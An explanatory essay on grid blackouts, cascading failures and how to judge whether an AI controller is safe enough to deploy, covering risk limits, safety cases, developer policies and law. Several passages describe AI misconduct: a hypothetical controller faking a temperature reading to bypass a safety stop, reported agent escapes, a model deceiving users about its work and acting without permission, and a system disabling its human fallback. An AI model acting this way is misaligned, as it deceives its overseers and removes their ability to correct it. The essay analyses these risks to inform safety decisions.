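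Spain's first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and within twenty seconds it had lost just over 2,000 megawatts in three steps. The Spanish government's inquiry puts the complete loss of voltage at 12:33:30. About 60 million people lost power, according to FAU (2025), a German university. The Wikipedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* lists at least seven deaths in Spain. Portugal's transmission grid was working again at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00 the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had restored 99.95 percent of demand.

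Both countries had relays that disconnect customers when the frequency falls. The relays did so, but they could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further, because lightly loaded lines push it up. A safeguard that measures one quantity can protect against many causes of failure and still miss a failure that involves a different quantity. Europe had never had a blackout of this kind, so a planner could not have found an example by studying its past blackouts.

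A safeguard started a blackout in Chile in February 2025. In *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (2025), Víctor Velar of the national grid coordinator explained that a major power line was carrying 1,800 megawatts from north to south, at 90 percent of its capacity. Relays at the two ends of such a line compare the current over a communication channel and disconnect the line if the readings differ, since a difference suggests that current is escaping. *Dynamic behaviour and instability during the 2025 Chilean blackout* (2026) reports that the relays wrongly disconnected the line after its communication channel came back into use. More than 90 percent of the population lost power, according to pv magazine (2025). Full recovery took over 18 hours, compared with three hours after a similar blackout in 2011. La Batalla reports that the energy minister told Chilean television that further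 failures during the restart caused the delay.

### How failures spread from one service to another

Chile's relays needed communications to protect a power line, and communications need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), by the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, models this mutual dependence. In the model, every power station needs one particular communication hub to control it, and every hub needs one particular power station for electricity. A station or hub works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main working part of its own network.

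Some power stations fail at random. Their hubs fail too, which cuts other hubs off from the main communication network. The power stations that depend on those hubs then fail, and failures keep spreading between stations and hubs until no more follow.

Let p be the share of power stations that survive the first failure, and P the share that still works at the end. If both networks are very large and random, and each station or hub has four links on average, the chance that one of them has a link to the main working part is 1 − e^(−4P). For a power network that does not depend on communications, P is therefore the largest solution of

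P = p(1 − e^(−4P)).

With mutual dependence, a power station and its hub both need such a link, so the equation becomes

P = p(1 − e^(−4P))².

| Share of power stations that fail first | Still working, power network alone | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 87 percent | 84 percent |
| 30 percent | 65 percent | 56 percent |
| 38 percent | 55 percent | 37 percent |
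| 39 percent | 54 percent | 0 |
| 50 percent | 40 percent | 0 |

When the first failure is small, dependence hardly matters. But as the first failure grows from 38 to 39 percent, the dependent networks go from partly working to not working at all, while the power network alone loses about one more percentage point. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, describes the same contrast between gradual decline and abrupt collapse. An operator who saw a dependent network cope with several small failures could therefore badly overestimate how much more damage it could withstand.

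Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a common way to make one network robust can make two interdependent networks more fragile. A network with a few very well-connected hubs usually survives random failures, because most failures hit minor nodes. When two such networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a minor node in the other, and the hub's many connections do not help if that node fails.

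The model behind this table is too simple to predict a country's breaking point. It leaves out the physical laws that govern electricity, and it ignores the batteries that can keep a phone mast running after its power station fails. It also leaves out the benefits of connection, such as a control room that can detect a distant fault and reroute power around it. Later work, including the similarly titled *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), covers networks in which only some nodes depend on a partner. With enough independent nodes, these networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly, so a battery or local generator can protect more than its own site.

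*From Vulnerability to Resilience* (2025), by Luke Kehoe of the network-testing company Ookla, provides some evidence on batteries by comparing Portugal's mobile networks during the blackout. On MEO, which had large batteries at many sites, the share of customers with no service peaked at just over 16 percent. On Vodafone it reached almost 70 percent, about eight hours after the blackout began. On DIGI, a new operator with little backup power, more than 90 percent of customers lost service within four hours, and many had none for over a day. Demand for mobile service had also jumped, because the blackout cut off home internet connections.

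Other services fail at different speeds. Water pumps stop at once, but a tank on a hill can keep taps running for hours. Shops cannot take cards without a network, and customers who go to get cash find the cash machines not working, as happened across Spain and Portugal according to Naishadham (2025), in *Spain and Portugal work to determine cause of huge blackout*. A hospital's backup generator needs diesel, but the pumps that fill the delivery lorry run on electricity.

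### Restarting a grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. To restart a dead grid without help from a neighbour, a process called a black start, operators begin with the few power stations that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric ones with a battery or a small diesel generator. They send power from one of these stations along a line to start another. They add customers a few districts at a time, because a small grid will collapse again if demand exceeds supply. Once several small grids are running, operators can join two of them only when their voltage, frequency and timing match.

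All this requires people in control rooms, power stations and substations to agree on what to switch and when. If their phones stop working, they have to send someone by car. Suppose a restart takes eight hours with working phones, but the phone network's batteries last only six. By then three-quarters of the work is done. If the rest goes five times as slowly, it takes another ten hours, and the blackout lasts 16 hours. Two more hours of battery power would have kept it to eight.

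After earlier attempts had failed, Portugal's two black-start power stations began working at 16:11 and 17:26, more than three and a half hours and nearly five hours after the blackout (ENTSO-E, 2025). Spain could draw power from France and Morocco, which still had it, and at 18:36 a line from Spain began to speed up Portugal's restart. This help would not have been available if the whole continent had lost power.

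Grid operators can keep their own communication lines, with batteries that outlast the public network's. Moving those links onto the public internet saves money, but restarting the grid after a blackout then depends on equipment that needs grid power. The recommendations of ENTSO-E's expert panel cover communication and black-start tests.

### How manual fallback is lost

When computers fail, people can sometimes restore a service by hand. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the old switches were still there and people knew how to use them.

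*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation takes away the practice people need to take over from it. Operators step in only when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Stephen Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested this on sixteen airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If the same is true of grid engineers, a retired engineer might remember how to close a breaker but struggle to work out which breaker to close.

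Skills may also decline quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, a type of growth, in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced an AI assistant for other colonoscopies, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so some of the fall may have had other causes, such as a heavier workload.

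Staff who understand a system can also leave. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that The Register blamed the slow recovery from the AWS outage on the departure of experienced engineers. Amazon did not explain in its summary why the recovery took so long, so this remains a plausible guess. There is slightly stronger evidence that written instructions can fail too. According to Akamai, which sells competing services, some customers had manual procedures for moving to other computers, but those procedures relied on AWS tools that were also down.

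Some work is too fast for people, however well they train. Certain fighter aircraft are so unstable that no pilot could fly them without a computer making constant corrections. In Spain, grid operators had to switch on shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists a lack of automation among the problems the inquiry identified. A more automated Spanish grid might have stayed on that day, so dependence on computers can prevent failures as well as make them worse. Automatic switches for the reactors would not need AI, and people could still operate them by hand during a slow restart.

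### Where AI now operates in infrastructure

Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is a guide for companies that want to add AI to these systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote it with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide says AI can save money and improve decisions, but warns that a model of an industrial process can drift over time and that AI may lead to safety processes being bypassed.

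Most of the AI that utilities use still only advises people, so a bad suggestion does harm only if someone follows it. That protection weakens if staff stop checking suggestions because they are usually good. On most days, the grid's spare capacity can make up for a poor demand forecast, so a forecasting model can become less accurate without anyone noticing. For example, a model trained on data from years when few homes had electric heating would underestimate evening demand by a little more each winter as more households installed it, and spare power stations would supply the difference. Operators may not discover how large the error has become until the coldest evening in a decade, when those stations are already in use.

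A few AI systems, such as Dubai's gas-turbine controller, control equipment directly. A safety bypass is more serious in these systems because the AI may be able to carry it out without persuading anyone. For example, a controller could learn to keep an overheating pump running by sending a false temperature to the device that is supposed to stop it. The controller would look more efficient until the pump failed.

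The thousand companies in the example might each buy controllers from a different supplier, but those suppliers might all build on the same AI model. Even different models often make the same mistakes, so a company that counted only suppliers would overestimate how independent the controllers were. Utilities publish too little about their AI for outsiders to tell how common such sharing is.

### Limiting the damage whatever the cause

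A railway can turn its signals red when something goes wrong, and a driverless car can often pull over. These fail-safe states work even when nobody foresaw the cause, provided something detects the problem. But stopping interrupts service, and if false alarms are frequent, staff will be tempted to switch the protection off.

A state that is safe for one machine can be harmful when millions enter it together. Windows deliberately crashes when a program running in its core tries to read memory it shouldn't, because continuing could damage data. This is sensible for one laptop, but after CrowdStrike's error the same precaution crashed computers in hospitals and airports. Spain's generators also disconnected to prevent damage to themselves, and together the disconnections brought down the grid.

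An aircraft can't stop in flight, so airliners switch to simpler control modes when their computers lose information they need. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The aircraft could still fly, but the confused crew stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. A simpler mode saves lives only if the people who take over are ready for it. On a power grid, the equivalent would be a basic program that balances supply and demand with large reserves, which would cost money even in years when nobody needed them.

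Operators can also limit a failure by splitting the grid into islands. In November 2006, after German engineers disconnected a line so that a cruise ship could pass underneath, overloads split the European grid into three islands. About 15 million households lost power, but no island collapsed completely, and operators rejoined them in under two hours. In 2025 the lines between Spain and France disconnected, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Spain and Portugal still blacked out because they were generating too little power by then.

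When a power grid splits, each part keeps running only if it can balance its own supply and demand. When the line between Chile's north and south disconnected, the north had 1,800 megawatts too much and the south 1,800 too little, and both parts collapsed. Preparing for a split is also expensive. Ten connected regions can share 1,000 megawatts of spare capacity against the loss of any one large power station. If each region has to run alone, each may need its own 1,000 megawatts, ten times as much in total.

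Using several suppliers limits how many companies one fault can reach. Suppose the thousand electricity companies use ten different controllers, with a hundred companies using each one, and the controllers fail independently. When one fails, the 50 crews restore half the affected companies on the first day and half on the second, which adds up to 150 company-days of outage. If each controller fails once in a thousand years, the average is 1.5 company-days a year, compared with 10.5 for a single shared system and about one for a thousand separate ones. Ten suppliers bring most of the benefit of a thousand, as long as they do not share a cloud provider or an AI model. But each supplier has less money for testing, and an engineer trained on one controller may not be much help with another.

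A staged update goes to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1 percent of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since promised to stage such updates. Staging does delay protection, because these updates help detect new kinds of attack. The other 99 percent of computers would have gone without this one for that hour.

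Staging also works much better for faults that appear immediately than for those that take time to appear. If ten companies try a new grid controller for a month without a failure, they have about 7,300 hours of operation. That is only enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the controller fails on average no more than once every 2,400 hours. Such a trial would almost certainly have missed the alarm bug of 2003. A trial in June would also miss a fault that appears only in frost.

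Regular rehearsal keeps a manual fallback usable. Suppose a black-start power station develops a fault once in 30 years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. With a test every three years, the interval that Digital Substation gives for black-start tests, the station has about a 5 percent chance of being broken when the country needs it. Yearly tests would reduce this to less than 2 percent. After 30 years without a test, the chance would be 63 percent.

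People need tests for the same reason, and testing them costs more. An operator could let engineers run one region by hand for a day every few months, but it would have to keep paying enough of them to do this, and their mistakes might cause small blackouts that the computer would have avoided. Training on simulators avoids that risk but covers only the emergencies somebody has programmed. For work that is too fast for people, the fallback has to be another computer, preferably a simple one that shares no software with the first and is tested by regularly taking over. The country whose grid engineers have retired would first need to find someone to teach the skills, which becomes harder every year it waits.

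## Deciding whether to deploy without a guarantee

Aircraft and nuclear power stations go into service without an absolute guarantee of safety. Regulators set a limit on the risk instead, and manufacturers and operators have to show that they meet it. An electricity company could deploy a new AI controller in the same way if somebody can choose a limit and check that the controller meets it.

### How other industries chose their limits

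Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours came from accident records. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, aircraft had about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or four per 10 million hours. The new target was less than one per 10 million hours, which engineers divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions, allowing each one per billion. For the European guidance, the training company Sassofia (2024) gives a starting rate of about one serious accident per million hours, also with a tenth due to systems. On those figures, the target only required new aircraft to be no worse than old ones. The two accounts may count different kinds of accident, but in both the target was close to what aircraft had already achieved.

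Investigators can check the overall target by counting accidents. If airliners fly 60 million hours a year, that target allows six accidents a year from system faults. Nobody can check a single failure condition this way, because a billion hours of testing would take too long. Manufacturers therefore calculate its probability from the failure rates of parts they can test. The US rule, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, requires analysis and, where necessary, tests on the ground, in flight or in a simulator.

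In aviation, no single fault may cause a catastrophe. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the FAA told manufacturers to assume that any part could fail on any flight, however unlikely that was. They also had to assume further failures on the same flight, unless the combination was extremely improbable. A grid operator could adopt the single-fault rule without knowing how often its AI controller will fail.

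The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began with the harm to people living near a nuclear power station. In 1986 it set the goal that a station should add no more than 0.1 percent to their existing risk of accidental death, with a similar goal for cancer. The best-known figure is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of severe damage to a reactor's core. One commissioner suggested it in his separate views on the 1986 policy, and the agency's advisory committee formally proposed it in 1987 (NRC, 1997). A 2000 NRC paper quotes the view that safety goals should guide the rules in general and not decide individual licences. That year the NRC also declined to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right.

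To estimate the risk of core damage, analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and multiply by the chance that the safeguards fail. Environmental groups and others objected in the 1980s that the NRC relied too heavily on such calculations, and it revised its policy on severe accidents partly in response. Its staff still treat defence in depth as a way to deal with what the calculations may have missed, according to another NRC document.

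The estimates can also be compared with the operating record. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have had severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the American figure, which the foreign reactors did not have to meet. The three at Fukushima failed together because one tsunami disabled their safeguards.

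A British court decided in 1949, after a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner, that employers must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call this reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The rule itself sets no numerical limit, but in 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, added some. It treated a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in almost all circumstances, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It based these levels on risks that people already ran, such as those in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. Between the limits, a company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and inspectors check the company's reasoning.

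Suppose a backup controller for the grid would cut the yearly chance of a blackout that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over 30 years it would save 27 lives on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £54 million, so the grid company has to buy the backup at £50 million and probably at £100 million, but could refuse at £1 billion. If such blackouts are a hundred times rarer than the engineers think, the benefit is only £540,000, and the company could reasonably refuse to pay even £50 million.

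### Harm that cannot be undone

Limits on risk have worked partly because regulators could learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and airlines fix the rest of the fleet. There is no record of AI systems causing catastrophes on the scale of a national collapse, and nobody would be left to learn from one that killed everyone.

The British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year also applies to each person separately. If 8 billion people each ran that risk independently, about 800,000 of them would die every year, but humanity would continue. If an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody at once, each person's risk would be the same, so the system would equally meet the limit, but humanity would have about a 1 percent chance of extinction every century.

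Some limits do account for how many people die together. The British regulator suggested in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people at an industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. Human extinction would kill 160 million times as many people, so a limit that tightened in proportion would allow it no more than once in 800 billion years. Nobody could show that an AI system meets that limit, which still doesn't count the people who would never be born.

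The limits carry over much better to harm that a country can recover from. Grid operators have decades of records on ordinary power cuts, so they could require an AI controller to cause no more power cuts than human operators did, and find out within a few years whether it met that standard.

### Expected harm when nobody knows the probability

Suppose the grid controller would save 100 lives a year by preventing small power cuts, but might cause a national blackout that kills 100,000 people. It saves lives on average if the yearly chance of that blackout is below 1 in 1,000. One expert puts the chance at 1 in 100, which means 1,000 expected deaths a year, and another puts it at 1 in a million, or one expected death every ten years. Ten years without a blackout would not show whose estimate is closer (see the calculations on testing).

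Averaging the two estimates gives about 500 expected deaths a year, nearly all of them from the pessimist's figure. The average would hardly change if the optimist lowered her estimate to one in a billion, so a decision based on the average would depend mostly on whether the company had invited the pessimist.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI, recommends a rule of this kind for AI development. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* proposes estimating each approach's total risk to society and halting any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. It also argues that lists of warning signs will always be incomplete, because a system that surpasses people may do things nobody could have expected. That seems right, but an estimate of the total risk would have to account for those same unexpected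 actions.

A company can avoid some of this difficulty by asking only whether it has good evidence that the chance is below 1 in 1,000. It can answer no without knowing the exact probability.

### Four arguments for calling an AI system safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Six British industries use the method, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to advanced AI. Developers would have to argue that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below a threshold, for example 0.1 percent. If the risk is 0.1 percent each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is about 5 percent. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes.

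The developers first describe the system and where it will run, then name the outcomes they want to rule out, such as a blackout that affects a million people for more than a day. They justify their assumptions about the setting, divide the system into parts, and argue that no part is likely to cause such an outcome by itself. Finally, they look for ways the parts could together cause one. Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument developers could use.

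- **Inability.** The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A red team works out how someone might use it to cause one, and designs easier tasks that the system would have to manage first. The developers then train the system on those tasks and show that it still fails.
- **Control.** The system could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained it, but the safeguards prevent this. The red team assumes that the system and some of its users will do their worst, and tries to get past the safeguards.
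- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend. They test it in many situations and argue that it will behave the same way in use.
- **Deference.** AI advisers judge the system safe, and they are at least as reliable as human experts.

Inability is the easiest argument to make for a weak system, but a controller that runs a national grid can obviously cause a blackout. The company would have to rely on control, and that argument would be only as good as the red team that tested it. To argue trustworthiness, the developers must also rule out failures on rare inputs that the tests missed, and the possibility that the system behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think this will probably take fundamental research advances. Deference requires someone to have already shown that the advisers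 are trustworthy.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* predicts that, as systems become more powerful, developers will move from arguing that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe towards relying on the judgement of credible AI advisors that it is safe. None of the 16 example arguments the paper assesses gets full marks for being practical, strong and applicable to very powerful systems. Developers would therefore have to rely on the least mature arguments for the most dangerous systems.

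A safety case also needs many claims to be true. If an argument depends on ten claims, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90 percent. A false claim removes the reason for thinking that a catastrophe won't happen, though it doesn't mean that one will. To be 99.9 percent sure of the whole argument, the developers would need to be about 99.99 percent sure of each claim. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. They also suggest that auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case.

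A safety case does not settle how safe is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what risk is unacceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about a given context, so a case for a controller that advises engineers in one region would not cover the same controller running the whole country.

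### What developers have promised

Most large AI developers have written policies on when they will add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of these policies, most of which name levels of dangerous capability that require stronger measures. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, the promise also applies during development. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment, in a policy it has since rewritten, to explain how it had reduced the risks from models with the wrong goals to "acceptable levels". Outsiders can't determine from either phrase how much risk would be too much.

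On 28 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and a further escape by one of its agents, OpenAI applied the idea of a safety case to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any training of their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

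OpenAI's training safety guidelines include a version of the risk case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, reports that someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training stops automatically. These rules are sensible, but everyone with a veto works for a company that loses ground to its competitors whenever the veto is used.

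The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about its reliance on listing risks one by one, and wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He also reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users about what it had done more than its predecessor did, and went ahead with tasks without permission.

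OpenAI resumed the paused training on 1 October, without internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Any safety case that assumed those systems were secure would have needed to be reviewed.

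Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November, every OpenAI research job that ran AI agents had to link to an approved safety case. A central system can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds. If that system itself fails, all jobs lose access, so research has a fail-safe state that the grid lacks.

OpenAI has also signed a safety agreement with four outside firms, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their safeguards and that monitors could detect reasoning behind such an attempt. An argument from trustworthiness depends on much the same claims. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators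 the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed limits on capability. Each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability, the company developing it would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argues that even a system with the right goals could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Capability limits avoid the need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but companies would need a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests measuring how well a model predicts text, along with other tests, though its chief scientist admits that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

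### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. They must then judge the remaining risk "acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but the Act sets no numerical limit for it. Suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure normally assess their own systems, without an outside body.

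High-risk uses include AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It is unclear whether this covers a controller that runs a grid. The text that the EU adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, which would include the controller. But an introductory note describes safety components of infrastructure as ones that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, which would seem to exclude the controller of a fully computer-controlled grid.

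The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models, however the models are used. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow what they publish. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with both the Californian and European rules.

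The US federal government has been less explicit. In June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that an officially voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system in practice, because the administration was restricting the release of new models. It added that nobody, including the officials, seemed to know what a developer had to show to get approval. If that is right, developers had no standard to work towards, and the public couldn't tell whether the officials were being too strict or too lenient.

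### A pause or "good enough"

Yampolskiy holds that partial safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, concludes that development should stop. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, he argues that every solution will be probabilistic and that a superintelligence would exploit even the smallest gap. He therefore thinks efforts to make AI safer encourage companies to continue, because they believe someone will find a solution in time. Writing before GPT-5, he called for a worldwide pause on the largest models while people debate what to do, but no such pause followed.

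Yampolskiy and Hunt disagree about whether imperfect safety work is worth doing. Yampolskiy told Hunt that it might raise the chance of AI that people can control from 1 percent to perhaps 2 percent, which may be better than nothing. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely, though neither had a way to measure the chance. Both estimates double the chance, but with 8 billion lives at stake, an extra percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, while an extra one in a trillion would save less than a hundredth of one life.

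Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that the real world offers no "perfect", only "good enough" and "not good enough", and that the standard for good enough depends on how the technology develops. He is right that demanding perfection would also rule out bridges and aircraft. But a standard is useful only if somebody stops when a system fails to meet it. When Hunt asked what would happen if AI suddenly became far more capable before anyone had a strong solution, Leike replied that Hunt already knew the answer. OpenAI still takes a similar approach to regulation. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published by the company, recommends agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them with experience, which works as long as people can recover from the early mistakes.

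Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, agrees with Yampolskiy that complete control of a superintelligence is impossible, but reaches a conclusion closer to Leike's. Haider argues that people should stop pursuing complete control, accept a small error rate, and put their resources into detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour. This approach is sensible for a demand forecast that gets slightly worse each winter. It is much less convincing for a failure that is over in seconds, or for a system that hides what it is doing. Both problems would be at their worst in the self-improving superintelligence Haider is writing about.

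### Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further than Hunt. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her fall from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that safety measures for AI may likewise only postpone a failure until the system is more powerful and can do more damage. They count any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a failure.

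The argument assumes that a failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues defend this by pointing out that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety takes ever greater precision while destruction takes none. They add that even if AI helps to improve safety, its ability to do harm will sometimes outpace those improvements by chance. These are good reasons to doubt an absolute guarantee, but they don't show that failure is certain, because if the risk falls fast enough over time, the total probability of failure stays below 100%.

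The argument can hold even if the later failure isn't certain. Suppose that without a safety measure, an AI system will certainly kill 10,000 people, after which everyone gives up on it. With the measure, it will probably never fail, but if it does, it will kill a million. The measure saves lives on average only if the chance of the later failure is below 1 percent. If the later failure would kill all 8 billion people, the chance has to be below 1 in 800,000. Anyone who thinks extinction is a real possibility therefore can't dismiss the argument just by denying that failure is certain.

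The assumption that everyone gives up after the first failure is important, because if companies rebuild the system and carry on, the larger failure may still happen and the 10,000 deaths will not have prevented it. Cappelen and colleagues respond to the objection that people learn from failures by saying that their reasoning applies again to every new attempt. That is true only if every attempt ends in failure. People can also learn from much smaller incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and it led OpenAI to change how it trains its models.

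The argument also assumes that a later failure will be worse. A grid controller with a fixed list of commands does not grow more powerful, but the harm from its failure can still grow, because more engineers retire with each year that passes without a failure. A blackout in the second year might have persuaded the country to keep them. The argument does apply here, but the solution is to keep the relays and continue training engineers. Cappelen and colleagues allow for something similar when they imagine handles fixed to the rock. The handles help the climber go higher, but she can also grab them as she falls, so the higher climb might be safer.

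They also assume that safety measures lead to more powerful systems. Some probably do, since better training can make a model reliable enough to sell, and the profits can pay for a larger one. Other measures limit power, such as a cap on what a controller can do or a decision not to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. Before adding a safeguard, a company should therefore ask whether it will then give the system more power, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster.

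### Choosing what a failure can reach

The safest choice is not to build the system, which makes most sense when nobody could recover from its failure. OpenAI says nobody should pursue AI that improves itself without human involvement until this can be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But not building a system means everyone loses its benefits, and one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals go ahead.

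People could instead build a system but keep it away from essential services. A model that designs medicines does not need to be connected to the electricity grid. This protects the grid only while the separation holds, and the agents that reached Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated. The electricity company would also have to secure its own systems and stop its staff from pasting the model's suggestions into the control system.

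If the company does want AI on the grid, it can let the system advise engineers who make the decisions. The engineers get better forecasts and keep some of their skills, but they lose the speed of automatic control, and they may start approving everything it recommends. Or the company can give the system control and keep a regularly tested fallback. The company could then apply the FAA's rule about single failures by assuming that the controller will fail and checking that the country can get its power back quickly.

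These choices affect how sure the company has to be. The controller in the earlier example saved 100 lives a year and could cause a blackout that killed 100,000. Suppose that with a fallback, it would save 90 lives a year, because some money would go to staff and drills, and a failure would kill 5,000. If it only gave advice, it would save 60 lives a year, and a failure would kill 1,000.

| Use of the AI system | Lives saved a year | Deaths if it fails | Saves lives on average if the yearly chance of failure is below | Years without failure needed to show this |
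|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 60 | 1,000 | 6 percent | 50 |
| Control with fallback | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8 percent | about 170 |
| Control without fallback | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 percent | 3,000 |

The last column uses 95 percent confidence. Twenty similar grids that used the same system for advice could collect 50 years of experience in two and a half years, if they faced different conditions. They would need 150 years to collect enough to justify control without a fallback. Keeping the fallback reduces the benefit by a tenth in this example, but lets the company accept a chance of failure 18 times as high.

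The numbers are invented, and the calculation covers only failures that leave the fallback working. A system that could persuade the engineers to stand down, or disable the equipment they need, might do as much harm with a fallback as without one. For such a system, the company would need a strong argument that the AI cannot interfere with the fallback before counting on the smaller number of deaths.
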